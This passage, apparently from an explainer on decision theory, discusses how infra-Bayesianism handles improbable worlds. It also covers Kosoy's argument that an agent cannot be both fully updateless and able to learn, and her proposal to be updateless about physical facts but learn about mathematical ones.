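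Infra-Bayesianism therefore removes the influence of worlds that the agent's observations rule out completely, but not of worlds that they make extremely improbable. Commenting on Demski's post, Kosoy wrote that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually disregarding worlds that didn't happen. She compared this to the problem of traps, where an agent that relies on its prior to stay safe can't discover every opportunity. She thinks an agent should be updateless about physical facts and learn about mathematical ones. Such an agent would keep paying Omega over coin tosses but eventually stop paying over digits of pi. She has proposed a formal criterion for such agents and believes it implies something like eventual learning, but she hasn't yet proved this.
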